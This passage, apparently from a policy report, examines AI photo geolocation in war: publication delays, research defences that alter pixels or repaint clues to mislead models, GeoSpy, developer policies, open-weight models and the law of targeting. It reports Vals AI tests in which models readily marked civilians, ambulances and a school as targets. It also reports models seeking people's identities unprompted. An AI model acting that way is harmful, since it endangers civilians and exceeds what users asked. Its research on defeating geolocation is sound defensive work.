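Ukraine's agreement with its journalists, which delays publication by three hours for civilian sites and 12 for military ones, is narrower than any of these bans. According to Ukrinform's *Journalists allowed to show military sites struck by enemy with 12-hour delay*, the joint statement also advises military administrations to tell the media more about the destruction within 24 hours. Because the delay ends without anyone's permission, officials cannot use it to hide an embarrassing strike.

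Order No. 73 keeps the results of strikes on military sites and critical infrastructure secret until officials publish them, with no fixed time limit. The joint statement that introduced the delays also called on journalists to comply strictly with the order. An editor who publishes a picture of a damaged depot 13 hours after the strike could therefore observe the delay and still violate the order.

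Institute of Mass Information's *Kharkiv, Sumy, Kherson journalists talk about working at shelling sites* reports that journalists in Kharkiv and Kherson wait three hours before publishing, or less if officials publish first, while those in Sumy wait only an hour. Alyona Yatsyna, a journalist in Sumy, said that Russian reconnaissance drones fly over the city and help the artillery aim in real time, so "there is no point in withholding it". Her newsroom starts with close-ups that may not reveal the place and publishes its hurried first shots last. Cropping like this does more to protect a site that the enemy is still looking for than one it has just fired at.

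Officials sometimes impose longer delays. On 21 November 2024 the regional administration in Dnipro kept journalists away from strike sites for about five hours, even though the damage included a rehabilitation centre and private houses. Its spokeswoman said this was to avoid helping the enemy aim, according to the Institute of Mass Information's *Dnipro media barred from filming the aftermath of Russian shelling*. Anonymous Telegram channels posted pictures freely, and only journalists who could lose their accreditation held back. In November 2023, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Photos and videos from the sites of attacks on civilian targets* (2023), Ukraine's southern command warned everyone "from MPs to ordinary residents" that emotional posts during air raids were helping Russian forces correct their fire.

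The complaint was still current in November 2026, when police and rescue officials met members of parliament. According to the officials' figures, reported in *Ukrainian police and emergency services defend restrictions on journalists* (Мирний, 2026), repeat strikes have killed 42 police and rescue workers on duty since the invasion began and seriously injured another 129. An emergency service representative acknowledged that regions have no uniform procedure for clearing journalists' material, and that some officials have forbidden journalists to publish anything, even about civilian sites.

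The deaths are a strong reason to keep people away from a strike site for a time, but they give little reason to restrict pictures. An attacker who wants to hit the rescuers doesn't need pictures to fire at the same coordinates again half an hour later. Cordons protect reporters from that second missile while still letting them film for publication three hours later.

Moscow now has its own rule, which is closer to Order No. 73 than to the delay. The Kyiv Independent's *Moscow bans publication of drone strike aftermath without official approval* reports that residents, media and emergency services in the city may not publish text or pictures of damage from drone attacks until official sources have done so, and that violators face fines. The authorities justified the ban as a measure against fake news.

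None of the Gulf rules that Amnesty International and CPJ describe has a time limit. Iran had no reconnaissance drones over Dubai, as Russia has over Sumy, so delaying the release of footage would have hindered Iran more than it hinders Russia. A wait of about a day, until the next clear satellite pass, would have removed most of the advantage that a video of a burning port has over a satellite image. Footage that shows where an air-defence battery is, or that a warhead failed to explode, stays useful for longer, and a state could keep banning it explicitly. Under such a rule, Ali's repost, which he deleted after three hours, would at worst have broken the waiting period.

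## Altering photos so that models cannot place them

Bans on filming are meant to keep pictures off the internet. Several research groups have tried the milder approach of altering a photo before its owner posts it, so that it looks ordinary to people but an AI model puts it in the wrong place. The researchers were concerned with stalkers, not armies, but a soldier who wants to post a picture from a base has much the same problem. Some methods change pixels by amounts too small to see, while others repaint the things in the picture that reveal the place.

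### Changes too small to see

A photo stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) shifts each number by at most 8, about 3 per cent of the range. Researchers call such changes adversarial perturbations. The hard part is choosing whether to raise or lower each number.

An image model condenses a photo into a long list of numbers that summarises its content. To find the part of that list that concerns geography, GeoShield first has GPT-4o describe the photo without mentioning anything that hints at the place. It converts this description into the same kind of list and subtracts it from the photo's, which should leave roughly the geographical part. GeoShield then adjusts the pixels in 200 small steps to move the photo's list away from the geographical part and towards the description's list. It does the same for individual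 objects, such as a distinctive tower.

The designers cannot inspect commercial models, so they calculate the changes on three public versions of CLIP. They expect these to work on the commercial ones because changes that mislead one network often mislead others.

GPT-4o placed 7.3 per cent of 1,602 Google Street View pictures within 1 km of their true location, but only 1.1 per cent after GeoShield had altered them. For Claude 3.5, the share fell from 4.9 to 0.1 per cent. GeoShield was less effective against Gemini 2.5, whose share fell from 8.7 to 4.7 per cent on the same pictures and from 18.2 to 10.4 per cent on the Im2GPS3k photos.

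GeoShield did worse on newer models in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team based at Fudan University in Shanghai. On the Californian photos that Luo and colleagues had taken, GeoShield roughly halved the share that GPT-5 placed within 1 km, but Claude Opus 4.5's share fell only from 19.4 to 17.1 per cent. GeoShield did halve Opus 4.5's share on a small set of street-level pictures. The team was promoting a rival method, so its results call for some caution.

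The rival method alters photos inside a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. It adjusts the intermediate steps until GeoCLIP, the network that matches photos with coordinates, associates the finished photo with a false location. This cut the share of photos that Opus 4.5 placed within 1 km of their true location to 2.3 per cent. The method was much weaker at hiding the general area, since Opus 4.5 still placed 36 per cent of the photos within 25 km, down from 57 per cent.

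### Repainting the clues

*VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026) changes the content of the picture. GPT-5 lists the clues in a photo and explains what each one reveals. Other programs find each clue and trace its outline, the owner chooses which clues to remove, and an image generator replaces them with something neutral. GPT-5 then examines the new picture, and the cycle repeats if the picture still reveals the location. In one street scene, VeilLens replaced a pub sign that advertised a regional beer.

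Jin and colleagues tested VeilLens on 500 dashboard-camera pictures from 20 cities, 18 of them in Germany. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the four models they tested it against, placed 40.2 per cent of the original pictures within half a kilometre of their true location, and 14.6 per cent of the repainted ones. GPT-5.2's share fell from 11.4 to 1.2 per cent. The method also worked on 200 street-level pictures from around the world, where Gemini 3 Flash's share fell from 14.5 to 4.5 per cent.

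The repeated checking matters because models can still place a photo without their best clue. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, give the example of a shopping street in Columbus, Ohio. When they removed the Tiffany & Co. shopfront the model had mainly relied on, it still answered Columbus from the rest of the scene. When they added a plaque with a Spanish-sounding name, it answered Coral Gables, Florida.

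*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents GeoShift, a defence based on planting false clues. The program picks a distant place that looks similar and edits the photo to match. For example, it made a picture of a sailing ship in San Diego look like one of Sydney by changing the ship's name, the lettering and the flag, and adding a faint caption naming Sydney. On 525 ordinary photos without landmarks, GeoShift cut the share that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of the true location from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent.

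The false location that a model assigns to an altered photo matters more to an army than to a stalking victim. An enemy that skipped the check against reference imagery might fire at that location, and people may live there.

| Defence | Photos | Model attacking | Within 1 km, before | Within 1 km, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoShield | Street View | GPT-4o | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GeoShield | Street View | Gemini 2.5 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
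| GeoShield, retested | California | GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| GeoShield, retested | California | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Fudan method | California | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 2.3% |
| GeoShift | ordinary photos worldwide | Gemini 3 Flash | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| VeilLens | dashboard camera | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 23.2% |
| VeilLens | dashboard camera | GPT-5.2 | 25.6% | 4.8% |

The rows use different photos, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The earlier estimate was that a model saves an analyst time when more than about one guess in 15, or 7 per cent, falls within 1 km. Several defences reduce a model's accuracy below that level. But Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 23.2 per cent on repainted pictures, about the same as Mythos Preview scored on unaltered Flickr photos in Anthropic's test.

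### Compression, newer models and image search

Social media platforms shrink and compress uploaded pictures, which could wipe out tiny changes to pixels, but so far this seems to be a minor problem. Liu and colleagues found that even after heavy compression or blurring, photos protected with GeoShield led to much larger location errors than unprotected photos. When the Fudan team shrank and compressed its protected photos, the average errors grew slightly. GeoShift's changes to signs and flags survived the same treatment almost intact.

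Deliberate cleaning is a bigger threat to this protection. The Fudan team put 150 of the most revealing photos through a published program for removing such perturbations. Opus 4.5 had placed none of the protected versions within 1 km of their true location, but after cleaning it placed 13 per cent of them within that distance, compared with 20 per cent of unprotected photos put through the same program.

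Shi and colleagues warn that perturbations tuned to particular models may quickly go out of date. An enemy can save a protected photo and try again with every new model, so the protection has to last as long as the base in the picture is in use. None of these teams tested the Gemini 4 and Fable models that led Bellingcat's 2026 tests.

Repainted clues should keep working for longer, because the original sign is no longer in the picture. But in 65 per cent of the cases where a model still found the right place despite GeoShift, it had detected that the clues contradicted one another and rejected the false ones. Contradictions are easier to detect when several photos of one place each point to a different false location, so Shi and colleagues suggest using the same false location for all of them.

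An attacker may also combine a model with other tools. In *GEO-Detective*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built an agent, a program in which a model chooses and uses tools. The agent estimates how hard a photo is to place and, when there are few clues, crops the photo to its useful parts or submits it to search engines such as Google and Yandex. On difficult Flickr photos, the agent named the right country 40.1 per cent of the time, against 35.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 alone, and it failed to give an answer half as often as o3.

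Zhang and colleagues then tried four defences. Altering the hidden location data made no real difference, because neither system relied on it. A false place name written on the picture cut o3's accuracy at naming the country from 50 to 39 per cent, and a small symbol meant to disrupt the model had almost no effect. The most effective defence was a visible notice that geolocation of the image was prohibited, which raised the share of photos for which o3 gave no answer from 33 to 94 per cent, and the agent's share from 21 to 84 per cent. The agent generally held up better than o3 against the defences. But a notice works only on a model that complies with it. A human analyst can ignore it, and it might draw attention to the photo.

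The experiment didn't use pixel changes like GeoShield's, so it doesn't show whether the agent would beat GeoShield. It might, because a search engine could find an untouched picture of the same building posted by somebody else, even if the altered photo contains no readable clue. The Fudan team tested its own method against a different agent, and the share of photos it placed within 1 km fell from 7 per cent to zero. That agent was already inaccurate, with a median error of 60 km on unprotected photos.

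Human analysts are harder to defend against than models. GeoShield gives no protection against them because it leaves a photo looking almost the same to a person. VeilLens removes clues that a person could use, but Jin and colleagues explicitly exclude from their scope experts who investigate by hand with outside knowledge. Molfar's analysts found the Pyatnashka base from the layout of its surroundings, and a program would have had to repaint most of the scene to hide that layout.

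The Pyatnashka clips were also video, whereas the Californian, Street View and dashboard-camera tests all used still pictures. VeilLens takes about 1.35 minutes of processor time per photo. At 25 frames a second, the 38-second clip that Jarvis and Taylor located has 950 frames, and altering them all would take about 21 hours of processor time. Every repainted wall would also have to look the same from one frame to the next.

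### What the caption gives away

Even a perfectly altered photo may still be located from the text posted with it. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) collected 1,080 street-level pictures from across South Korea for their KoreaGEO test set and gave each one two captions. The functional caption resembles an ordinary post about someone's day, and the high-risk caption resembles a check-in that names the place or something near it. They tested ten models on the pictures alone and with each kind of caption.

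Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, placed 15.9 per cent of the pictures within 1 km of their true location without a caption and 56.5 per cent with a high-risk caption. Its share within 20 km rose from 42 to 98 per cent. GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, rose from 3.1 to 21.9 per cent within 1 km, which is better than Gemini did without a caption. Ordinary captions had mixed effects and made several models slightly worse, perhaps because a phrase about a shop near a station fits thousands of places.

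An AI model wrote the captions, and the revealing ones were designed to give away a lot, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to typical posts. But words have helped reveal locations in war. The first clue to the Kyiv workshop was the 1+1 reporter's remark about T-72 tanks, which software that edits only the picture would have left in place.

### How far off is far enough for a barracks

Jin and colleagues count a guess within 10 km of the true location as a failure of privacy. That threshold is sensible for somebody who wants to hide which town they live in. For a barracks, the right threshold depends on how much ground the enemy is willing to search and what it already knows.

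Suppose again that an analyst needs ten minutes to check the ground within 1 km of a guess. The area grows with the square of the distance, so checking everything within 10 km takes about 17 hours, and within 25 km about 104 hours. Nobody would spend that long on one soldier's selfie, but for a barracks that several hundred men will occupy for months, ten analysts could cover the 25 km circle in a day and a half. A 100 km circle would take one analyst most of a working year. A more reasonable threshold for protecting a barracks is therefore an error somewhere between 25 and 100 km, if the enemy has no other information. VeilLens often fails by that standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 52.8 per cent of the repainted pictures within 100 km, down from 87.2.

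Protecting photos also adds less to the enemy's work than one might expect from the percentages. If analysts search the full 10 km around every guess, they spend about 22 hours for each original picture they locate and 46 hours for each repainted one. Doubling the work would deter a small group with two analysts but would hardly deter a general staff.

But the enemy often has other information about where a photo was taken. Molfar already knew that the Pyatnashka brigade was in Donetsk, so altering a video to make every model answer Lviv would not have helped the brigade. An army needs to know whether an analyst who knows the right town can still match the altered photo to a building. None of these teams tested this, and until somebody does, a large average error is weak evidence that a photo is safe to post from a base.

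### Posting late, cropping or not posting

Waiting to post a photo until the unit has left costs nothing and protects against models, human analysts and careless captions. This would suit a field camp or a convoy, but it does little for a permanent base, because pictures of its buildings stay useful for years, as Hamas's plan for Nahal Oz showed.

Cropping is less reliable than it looks, partly because people don't know which details matter. In the VeilLens tests, blurring readable text with software reduced the share of photos that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed within half a kilometre only from 40.2 to 37.6 per cent. When Wang, Shao and Kim hid text by hand in 120 pictures of Korean shopping and leisure areas, accuracy fell substantially for nearly all the models, probably because signs carried more of the information there. A tight portrait against a blank wall would hide the location better than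 either method, from people as well as models, provided that the soldier also leaves off the location tag. Such a tag gave Alexei Lebedev away.

Of these measures, only not posting leaves the enemy with no picture, but it is also the one soldiers most often fail to follow. Protective software is most useful for people who will post anyway, against an enemy that runs a model over thousands of pictures and follows up only those that are easy to place.

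An army that wanted such software would first have to decide who runs it. In its standard form, VeilLens sends the unprotected photo to OpenAI. Jin and colleagues also tried an open-weight model on their own machine, so that no outside company saw the pictures. In a test on 100 dashboard-camera pictures, the share that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of their true location fell from 51 per cent to 24 per cent with the open-weight model and to 13 per cent with GPT-5.

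Shi and colleagues suggest a simpler tool that warns the owner that a photo is risky without altering it. This may be better for soldiers, because a warning on the phone would come before the upload, when the soldier could still crop the picture, keep it for later or delete it, whereas Israel's Morpheus system flags a post after an enemy could have copied it.

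## Restricting the models, the tools and the reference imagery

After a soldier posts a photo, companies and governments can still try to protect the soldier by limiting access to the programs that locate photos and to the maps and satellite pictures that confirm a match. They have tried both, though in the best-known case they were worried about stalkers rather than armies.

### GeoSpy, from free accounts to police licences

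GeoSpy is a program for locating photos, made by Graylark Technologies of Boston for police and other government agencies. According to heise's *Graylark closes public access to AI tool for geolocation*, the company launched it in 2024 after training it on millions of images from around the world. It estimates a location from vegetation, road surface, building style and the distance between buildings. At first it could name a city or an area, but not a street or a house.

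For several months anyone could open a free GeoSpy account. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use* reports that many people posted videos marvelling at the results, and that some asked for help stalking particular women. Graylark's founder aggressively rejected those requests but left the tool open. The company closed it to the public in January 2025, after 404 Media contacted him for comment. That request is the documented trigger, though stalking was probably the underlying reason. PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (2025) covered the closure on 24 January.

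The public soon had the ability again after the closure. On 18 April, PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) described the same privacy worries about OpenAI's new models, o3 and o4-mini, which were available to ordinary ChatGPT users. By June a version of o4-mini had come first in Bellingcat's geolocation test.

Police forces also became GeoSpy customers. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes ‘GeoSpy’, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* quotes an October 2024 email in which an official in the Los Angeles police's robbery and homicide division asked for one licence. 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying ‘GeoSpy’, an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds* later confirmed that Los Angeles and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office in Florida had bought access, the first purchases by named agencies. By the time of the first report, GeoSpy could sometimes give police a specific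 address, even for a photo taken in a windowless room.

*Cops Can Use AI to Pinpoint Your Home with Just One Photo* (Cox, 2026) reported in October that the tool, now called Raven, "says it can pinpoint a specific house" from one interior photo. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of that claim. A windowless room shows no soil, plants or street, so the program presumably has to match the room itself against interior pictures, such as those in property listings. If so, it can only find rooms that have already been photographed, which would make it better at finding American homes than barracks. But the same principle can work in war. The investigators who retraced Rybar's search for the Kyiv tank workshop suggested comparing the workshop with older photos of each plant, and a program with a collection of factory interiors might do that in seconds.

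Closing GeoSpy to the public shut out journalists and human-rights investigators as well as stalkers. 404 Media could test the tool only because it was open. Governments that Graylark accepts as customers can still use it, although no public report names a military customer. The closure probably hinders lone attackers and small armed groups the most, but they can now use other models.

Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, objected to how the paying customers might use the tool. He told 404 Media that using it on a photo that is evidence in a serious case is different from using it in bulk on people suspected of nothing. He also feared that wrong locations would lead police to arrest bystanders. An army that relied on a wrong location could do far more harm, since someone under arrest can at least contest the evidence.

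### What the developers' policies forbid

General-purpose models have far more users than GeoSpy had, and their developers consider locating a photo a legitimate use. Responding to the April 2025 reports, OpenAI listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the uses of its new models. It said it had trained them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and that it acted against abuse.

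OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, ban developing, procuring or using weapons. They also forbid monitoring or profiling people through their private information without authorisation. Anyone who wants to use the models for national security, police or intelligence work needs the company's approval. None of the rules mentions image geolocation.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans software for targeting or fire control, for battlefield management, and for tracking people's locations without their consent, including through data collected earlier. It also bans locating people from anonymous activity in order to harm them. Journalism is exempt as long as it does not serve one of the banned purposes. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* from the policy tracker ConductAtlas.

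Under rules like these, the same request can be allowed or forbidden depending on who makes it and why. Rybar and the investigators who retraced its steps both tried to locate the workshop from the same television footage. If both had asked Claude where it was, only Rybar would have broken the policy. A model receives only the picture and the question, so it cannot tell the two apart unless the user reveals the purpose. Anthropic had this difficulty with a user who was buying equipment for Russian defence customers, because each request for a quote or a supplier's name looked mundane by itself.

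Anthropic also added classifiers, separate programs that detect and block forbidden requests, after finding people using Claude for weapons development. It concedes that they will be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. Classifiers can help when the forbidden subject is distinctive. In one biology case, they blocked a researcher's requests on the stronger models, so the researcher could use only the company's weakest ones. A request to locate a street scene isn't distinctive, so a classifier strict enough to catch someone looking for targets would also block people checking a holiday photo or a news picture.

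Anthropic may write contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission. Its 2025 support page *Exceptions to our usage policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what it may allow, but keeps the bans on weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships rule out mass domestic surveillance and decisions on the use of force without appropriate human judgment. An approved intelligence service could apparently use either company's models to locate photos. The policies therefore limit which governments can use the models more than they limit the use of photo geolocation in war.

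### Vals AI's tests of target identification

An AI model can help with targeting even if the company that sells it forbids that use. Vals AI, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested this by asking models to pick out people and targets in drone and satellite pictures. Most of the drone pictures came from a three-dimensional model of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, reporters and medics. The satellite pictures were real and showed Minab, in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex.

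Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that no classifier blocked any of the requests. According to Terrill's *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (2026), about half of the models identified targets immediately. The rest did not refuse reliably. Vals AI calls refusals "uncommon", which suggests less resistance than Terrill's figure does, but Terrill counted models and Vals AI may have counted requests.

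In the drone pictures, models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. Many marked the school in Minab. Vals AI says the United States bombed that school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

Vals AI tested whether models would help. It did not establish how well they would work in a real weapons system or ask any model to locate a photo. The results still matter here because models typically refused when asked outright to decide on a strike, but would supply information that someone else could use to decide. Working out where a picture was taken comes earlier than marking a soldier in it and looks more innocent, so there is little reason to expect models to refuse it more often.

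Some models have declined to locate photos, perhaps for privacy reasons. GPT-4o gave Luo and colleagues few answers about their photos from California, many of which were selfies or pictures of houses. Its successor, GPT-5, answered more often. A soldier's selfie might trigger such a safeguard, but a picture of an empty depot probably would not, because it shows nobody whose privacy needs protecting.

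If developers made their models refuse all wartime pictures, the refusals would mainly hurt people without the support of an intelligence service. Investigators have already lost good tools for unrelated reasons. OpenAI replaced its older models in August 2025 and later brought back GPT-4o because of complaints, but GIJN, the investigative journalism network, noted that the models that had done best in Bellingcat's tests remained unavailable.

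Developers could instead vet users. Anthropic already lets cybersecurity and life-sciences researchers apply for looser limits, and a similar programme for locating photos could admit newsrooms and human-rights groups. Bellingcat would qualify easily, but the volunteers who helped Jarvis and Taylor search the rivers of Donetsk and Luhansk would find it much harder. Molfar would be hard to classify because it checks news reports and also says it sends target reports to Ukrainian intelligence.

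### What open-weight models leave available

Developers of closed models can also ban accounts, as Anthropic did with the Iran-linked user who compiled handbooks on the US Navy. A ban interrupts the work, and the investigation behind it can lead the developer to warn the authorities. But determined users come back, and in one of Anthropic's biology cases the operator of a banned platform regained access within days. The platform also sent other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse.

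A user who has downloaded the model has no account to ban. Anthropic's tests give some idea of how much a person shut out of every closed model could still do with Kimi K3.

| Task | Best closed model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Photos placed within 1 km | 23.7% (Mythos Preview) | 16.7% |
| Median error in finding a person's home from a week of posts | 20.1 km (Mythos Preview) | 26.4 km |
| Simulated drone launches that hit a vehicle | 20% (Opus 5) | 1.6% |

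Restricting closed models would slow photo geolocation only modestly. If an analyst again spends ten minutes checking each guess, successfully locating a photo takes an hour with Kimi K3, against 42 minutes with Mythos Preview. Someone who had been using Opus 5 would lose about four minutes per photo. The restriction would be a much greater obstacle to people who want software to steer a drone, since Kimi K3 hit the vehicle less than a tenth as often as Opus 5.

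The middle row comes from a test on written posts, which matter because people often post words with their pictures. Anthropic gave the models a search tool and a week of tweets from each of 1,697 people, taken from a collection published in 2010, and asked where each person lived. For 135 of them, at least one of the six models reliably guessed within a kilometre of home. Most of those 135 had named a campus building, a venue or a street. Kimi K3's median error was 26.4 km, close to the best result, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York, where many of the users lived. Kimi K3 used the search tool for only 57 per cent of the users and might have done better if it had used it for all of them.

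The models also regularly tried to work out who the people were, although nobody had asked them to. Two of Anthropic's models took a grandmother's surname from a memorial post and searched surname or genealogical records, but their guesses were still 87 to 95 km from the person's home. A policy that binds users does not cover steps a model takes without being asked.

Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, since it sells closed models, competes with Chinese developers, and uses the same publication to argue for protecting the democracies' lead in advanced chips. But the Californian test, run a year earlier by researchers with no such stake, found a larger gap. In that test, the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick reached 38 per cent of the best closed model's score, while in Anthropic's, Kimi K3 reached 70 per cent of Mythos Preview's. The tests used different photos and thresholds, so they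 only suggest that the gap is narrowing.

It isn't obvious what the developer of an open-weight model could remove before release. Anthropic attributes the big improvement in its strongest models to better knowledge of the world and better vision. The ability to recognise roof tiles, road markings and pub names makes a model good at locating photos, and removing it would make the model worse at ordinary tasks. A developer can train a model to refuse to locate photos, but anyone who has downloaded it can train it further, so the refusals may not last. Anthropic calls for urgent research on the problem but offers no solution.

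Running a large model also takes expensive computers. A general staff can buy them, but a small armed group may have to rent them from a company that can refuse, which leaves some control over the weakest users.

Limits on open-weight models would hurt human-rights investigators. Open-weight models are the only ones that no company can withdraw halfway through an investigation. An organisation can also run them on its own machines, so it never has to send a witness's photo to an outside company. That might matter a good deal to someone documenting abuses by a government that has contracts with the big developers.

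### Metadata, live maps and satellite pictures

Most social media platforms already strip the hidden coordinates from uploaded photos, which protects users against anyone who relies on location data. PetaPixel points out that GeoSpy works without such data. The removal also deprives investigators of the time recorded in the original file.

Platforms still invite users to add a visible place name to their posts. These tags revealed that Alexei Lebedev was at the training ground and that the volunteer was at the Kherson country club. A platform could switch off place tags in a war zone without removing or altering the pictures. This would hinder investigators such as Molfar and the Atlantic Council, which both searched for posts by tag, but much less than a ban on filming would.

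Map companies have switched off live information during wars. Early on 24 February 2022, before Russia announced its invasion of Ukraine, researchers in California noticed a traffic jam on Google Maps on the Russian side of the border, near Belgorod. A few days later Google disabled the live traffic layer in Ukraine, along with its display of how busy shops and other places were. Drivers using navigation still received traffic information. Google did the same in Israel and Gaza in October 2023. The layer is built from location data sent by phones, so it can reveal a moving military column that no one has photographed. Switching it off hardly affects investigators, because they mostly work after the event and the layer shows only current traffic.

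Limits on satellite pictures hinder military geolocation more, because almost every careful match in a war depends on such pictures as reference imagery. Governments and companies have disagreed about what to withhold. In November 2024 Andriy Kovalenko, the head of a Ukrainian government centre against disinformation, complained that updated pictures on Google's maps showed the positions of Ukrainian military systems. Google replied that the pictures were more than a year old. In March 2025, while pressing Kyiv to negotiate, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite pictures that Washington pays for, then restored it within days.

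After the July 2026 attack on Muwaffaq Salti, satellite images were blurred at Washington's request, and an American newspaper had to rely on the enemy's pictures of an American base. An army that can use its own satellites or an ally's can ignore such a limit, but the people who check official claims usually have neither. Jarvis and Taylor had already lost a possible check in a similar way when Mapillary withdrew its street-level pictures of Ukraine.

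Small armed groups depend on public imagery, so restricting it could slow them down. But it would also make a model's mistakes harder to catch. Without a satellite picture to check the model's guess, a careful attacker has to give up or send a drone, while a careless one can fire anyway. Blurring a whole town could therefore stop the more careful attackers but still leave residents exposed to the others.

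Delaying the release of new pictures by some days avoids most of this. It keeps an attacker from using fresh images to judge the result of a strike or find a convoy, while the older archive stays open to everyone. Jarvis and Taylor dated their video from a roof extension that appeared in pictures from 2020, so even a month's delay would not have affected them. A delay would not protect a permanent base, whose outline is already in the archive.

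### How the law treats an inferred location

In February 2026 Privacy International, a campaign group in London, published *Nowhere to Hide*, a report written for a project with three universities and funded by the UK AI Security Institute. It argues that vision-language models can turn an ordinary photo into sensitive personal information. It warns of covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and stalking, and of people becoming afraid to speak or assemble. It also warns that platforms might make money from locations they infer from users' pictures. An army could then perhaps buy those locations from a data broker, as adversaries of the United States seem to have done with phone records.

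The group calls for harmonised approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance, and for closing gaps in accountability. The proposals are broad, and military use is only a small part of the concern. "Dual-use" comes last in a list of about a dozen risks. One practical form of harmonised assessment would have every developer, including those that release open-weight models, publish how often a new model places unpublished photos within a kilometre of where they were taken. This would not hinder journalists and might help them choose a tool, but it would not be enough to stop misuse.

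European data protection law already covers part of the problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and lists location data as one way of identifying someone. The EU's top court held in 2017 that opinions and assessments about a person can also be personal data. A model's estimate of where a named soldier was standing should therefore qualify even if it is wrong, and a company that produces such estimates needs a legal basis even if the soldier posted the photo publicly.

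The GDPR does not cover locating a picture of a depot with nobody in it, because the picture relates to no identifiable person. Some of the most useful pictures for targeting are of this kind. The regulation also excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, including national security, and separate rules cover the police. The GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with journalism through exemptions, which gives Bellingcat's work some protection, though how much varies by country.

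Other privacy laws fit inferred locations badly because their drafters had phones in mind. The EU's older directive on electronic communications defines location data as data, processed in a network or by a communications service, that shows where a user's equipment is. California's law protects "precise geolocation" but defines it as data derived from a device. Lawyers could dispute whether that definition covers a location inferred from a church spire in a photograph.

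Enforcement is difficult even where the law is clear. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-search service from photos scraped off the internet. The company has no office in the EU and disputes the regulators' authority. A foreign company that worked out where Europeans' photos were taken for paying customers could dispute it too.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not ban image geolocation, though it bans some related practices, such as scraping faces indiscriminately to build recognition databases. Its list of high-risk police uses doesn't mention locating photos either, although it could cover a tool used to judge the reliability of evidence or to profile suspects. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including open-weight ones, must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice for this duty singles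 out biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers must also consider other risks, but nobody has told them to include photo geolocation.

The act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them, so a private contractor working for an army has the same exemption as the army. The act would apply to Graylark's sale of Raven to a European police force, but not to a version of the software that the company supplied only to a defence ministry.

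## The duty to verify targets and the legal position of civilians who supply images

Even with the right coordinates from a photo, the officers who plan and order a strike have a duty under the law of war to know what is there, and who is inside, when the weapon lands. The same law determines when the enemy may attack the civilian who took the photo or worked out its location.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

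The rule of distinction allows an army to attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. The Kyiv workshop that refitted captured tanks easily fits that definition. Its employees were still civilians, so Russian planners had to weigh their likely deaths under the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

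Article 57 of the protocol also requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. The duty rests on the officers, not on whoever found the place. Article 57 required the officers who decided to fire on the base in Donetsk, but not Molfar's analysts, to find out whether prisoners were still there.

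More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, Jordan and the Gulf monarchies. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Customary law, the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding, applies to those three states and to armed groups. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) listed the duty to verify targets as a customary rule in a 2005 study, and the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also calls for feasible precautions before an attack. American planners in the war with Iran therefore had much the same duty as Russian planners in Ukraine, though a lawyer would have to base the argument on state practice instead of Article 57.

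### The restaurant in Kramatorsk

At 7:29 p.m. on 27 June 2023, a Russian cruise missile hit the Ria Lounge, a pizza restaurant in the centre of Kramatorsk, in eastern Ukraine. It killed 13 people, two of them servicemen, and injured 60. *Out of Control*, a July 2026 report by Ottinetti, Morhoieva and colleagues for Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian group that documents war crimes, uses the strike to examine how the duty to verify applies when the target is a group of people who may leave. Truth Hounds is not a detached investigator, because one of its documenters, the writer Viktoriia Amelina, died in the attack, but it interviewed 22 witnesses and survivors.

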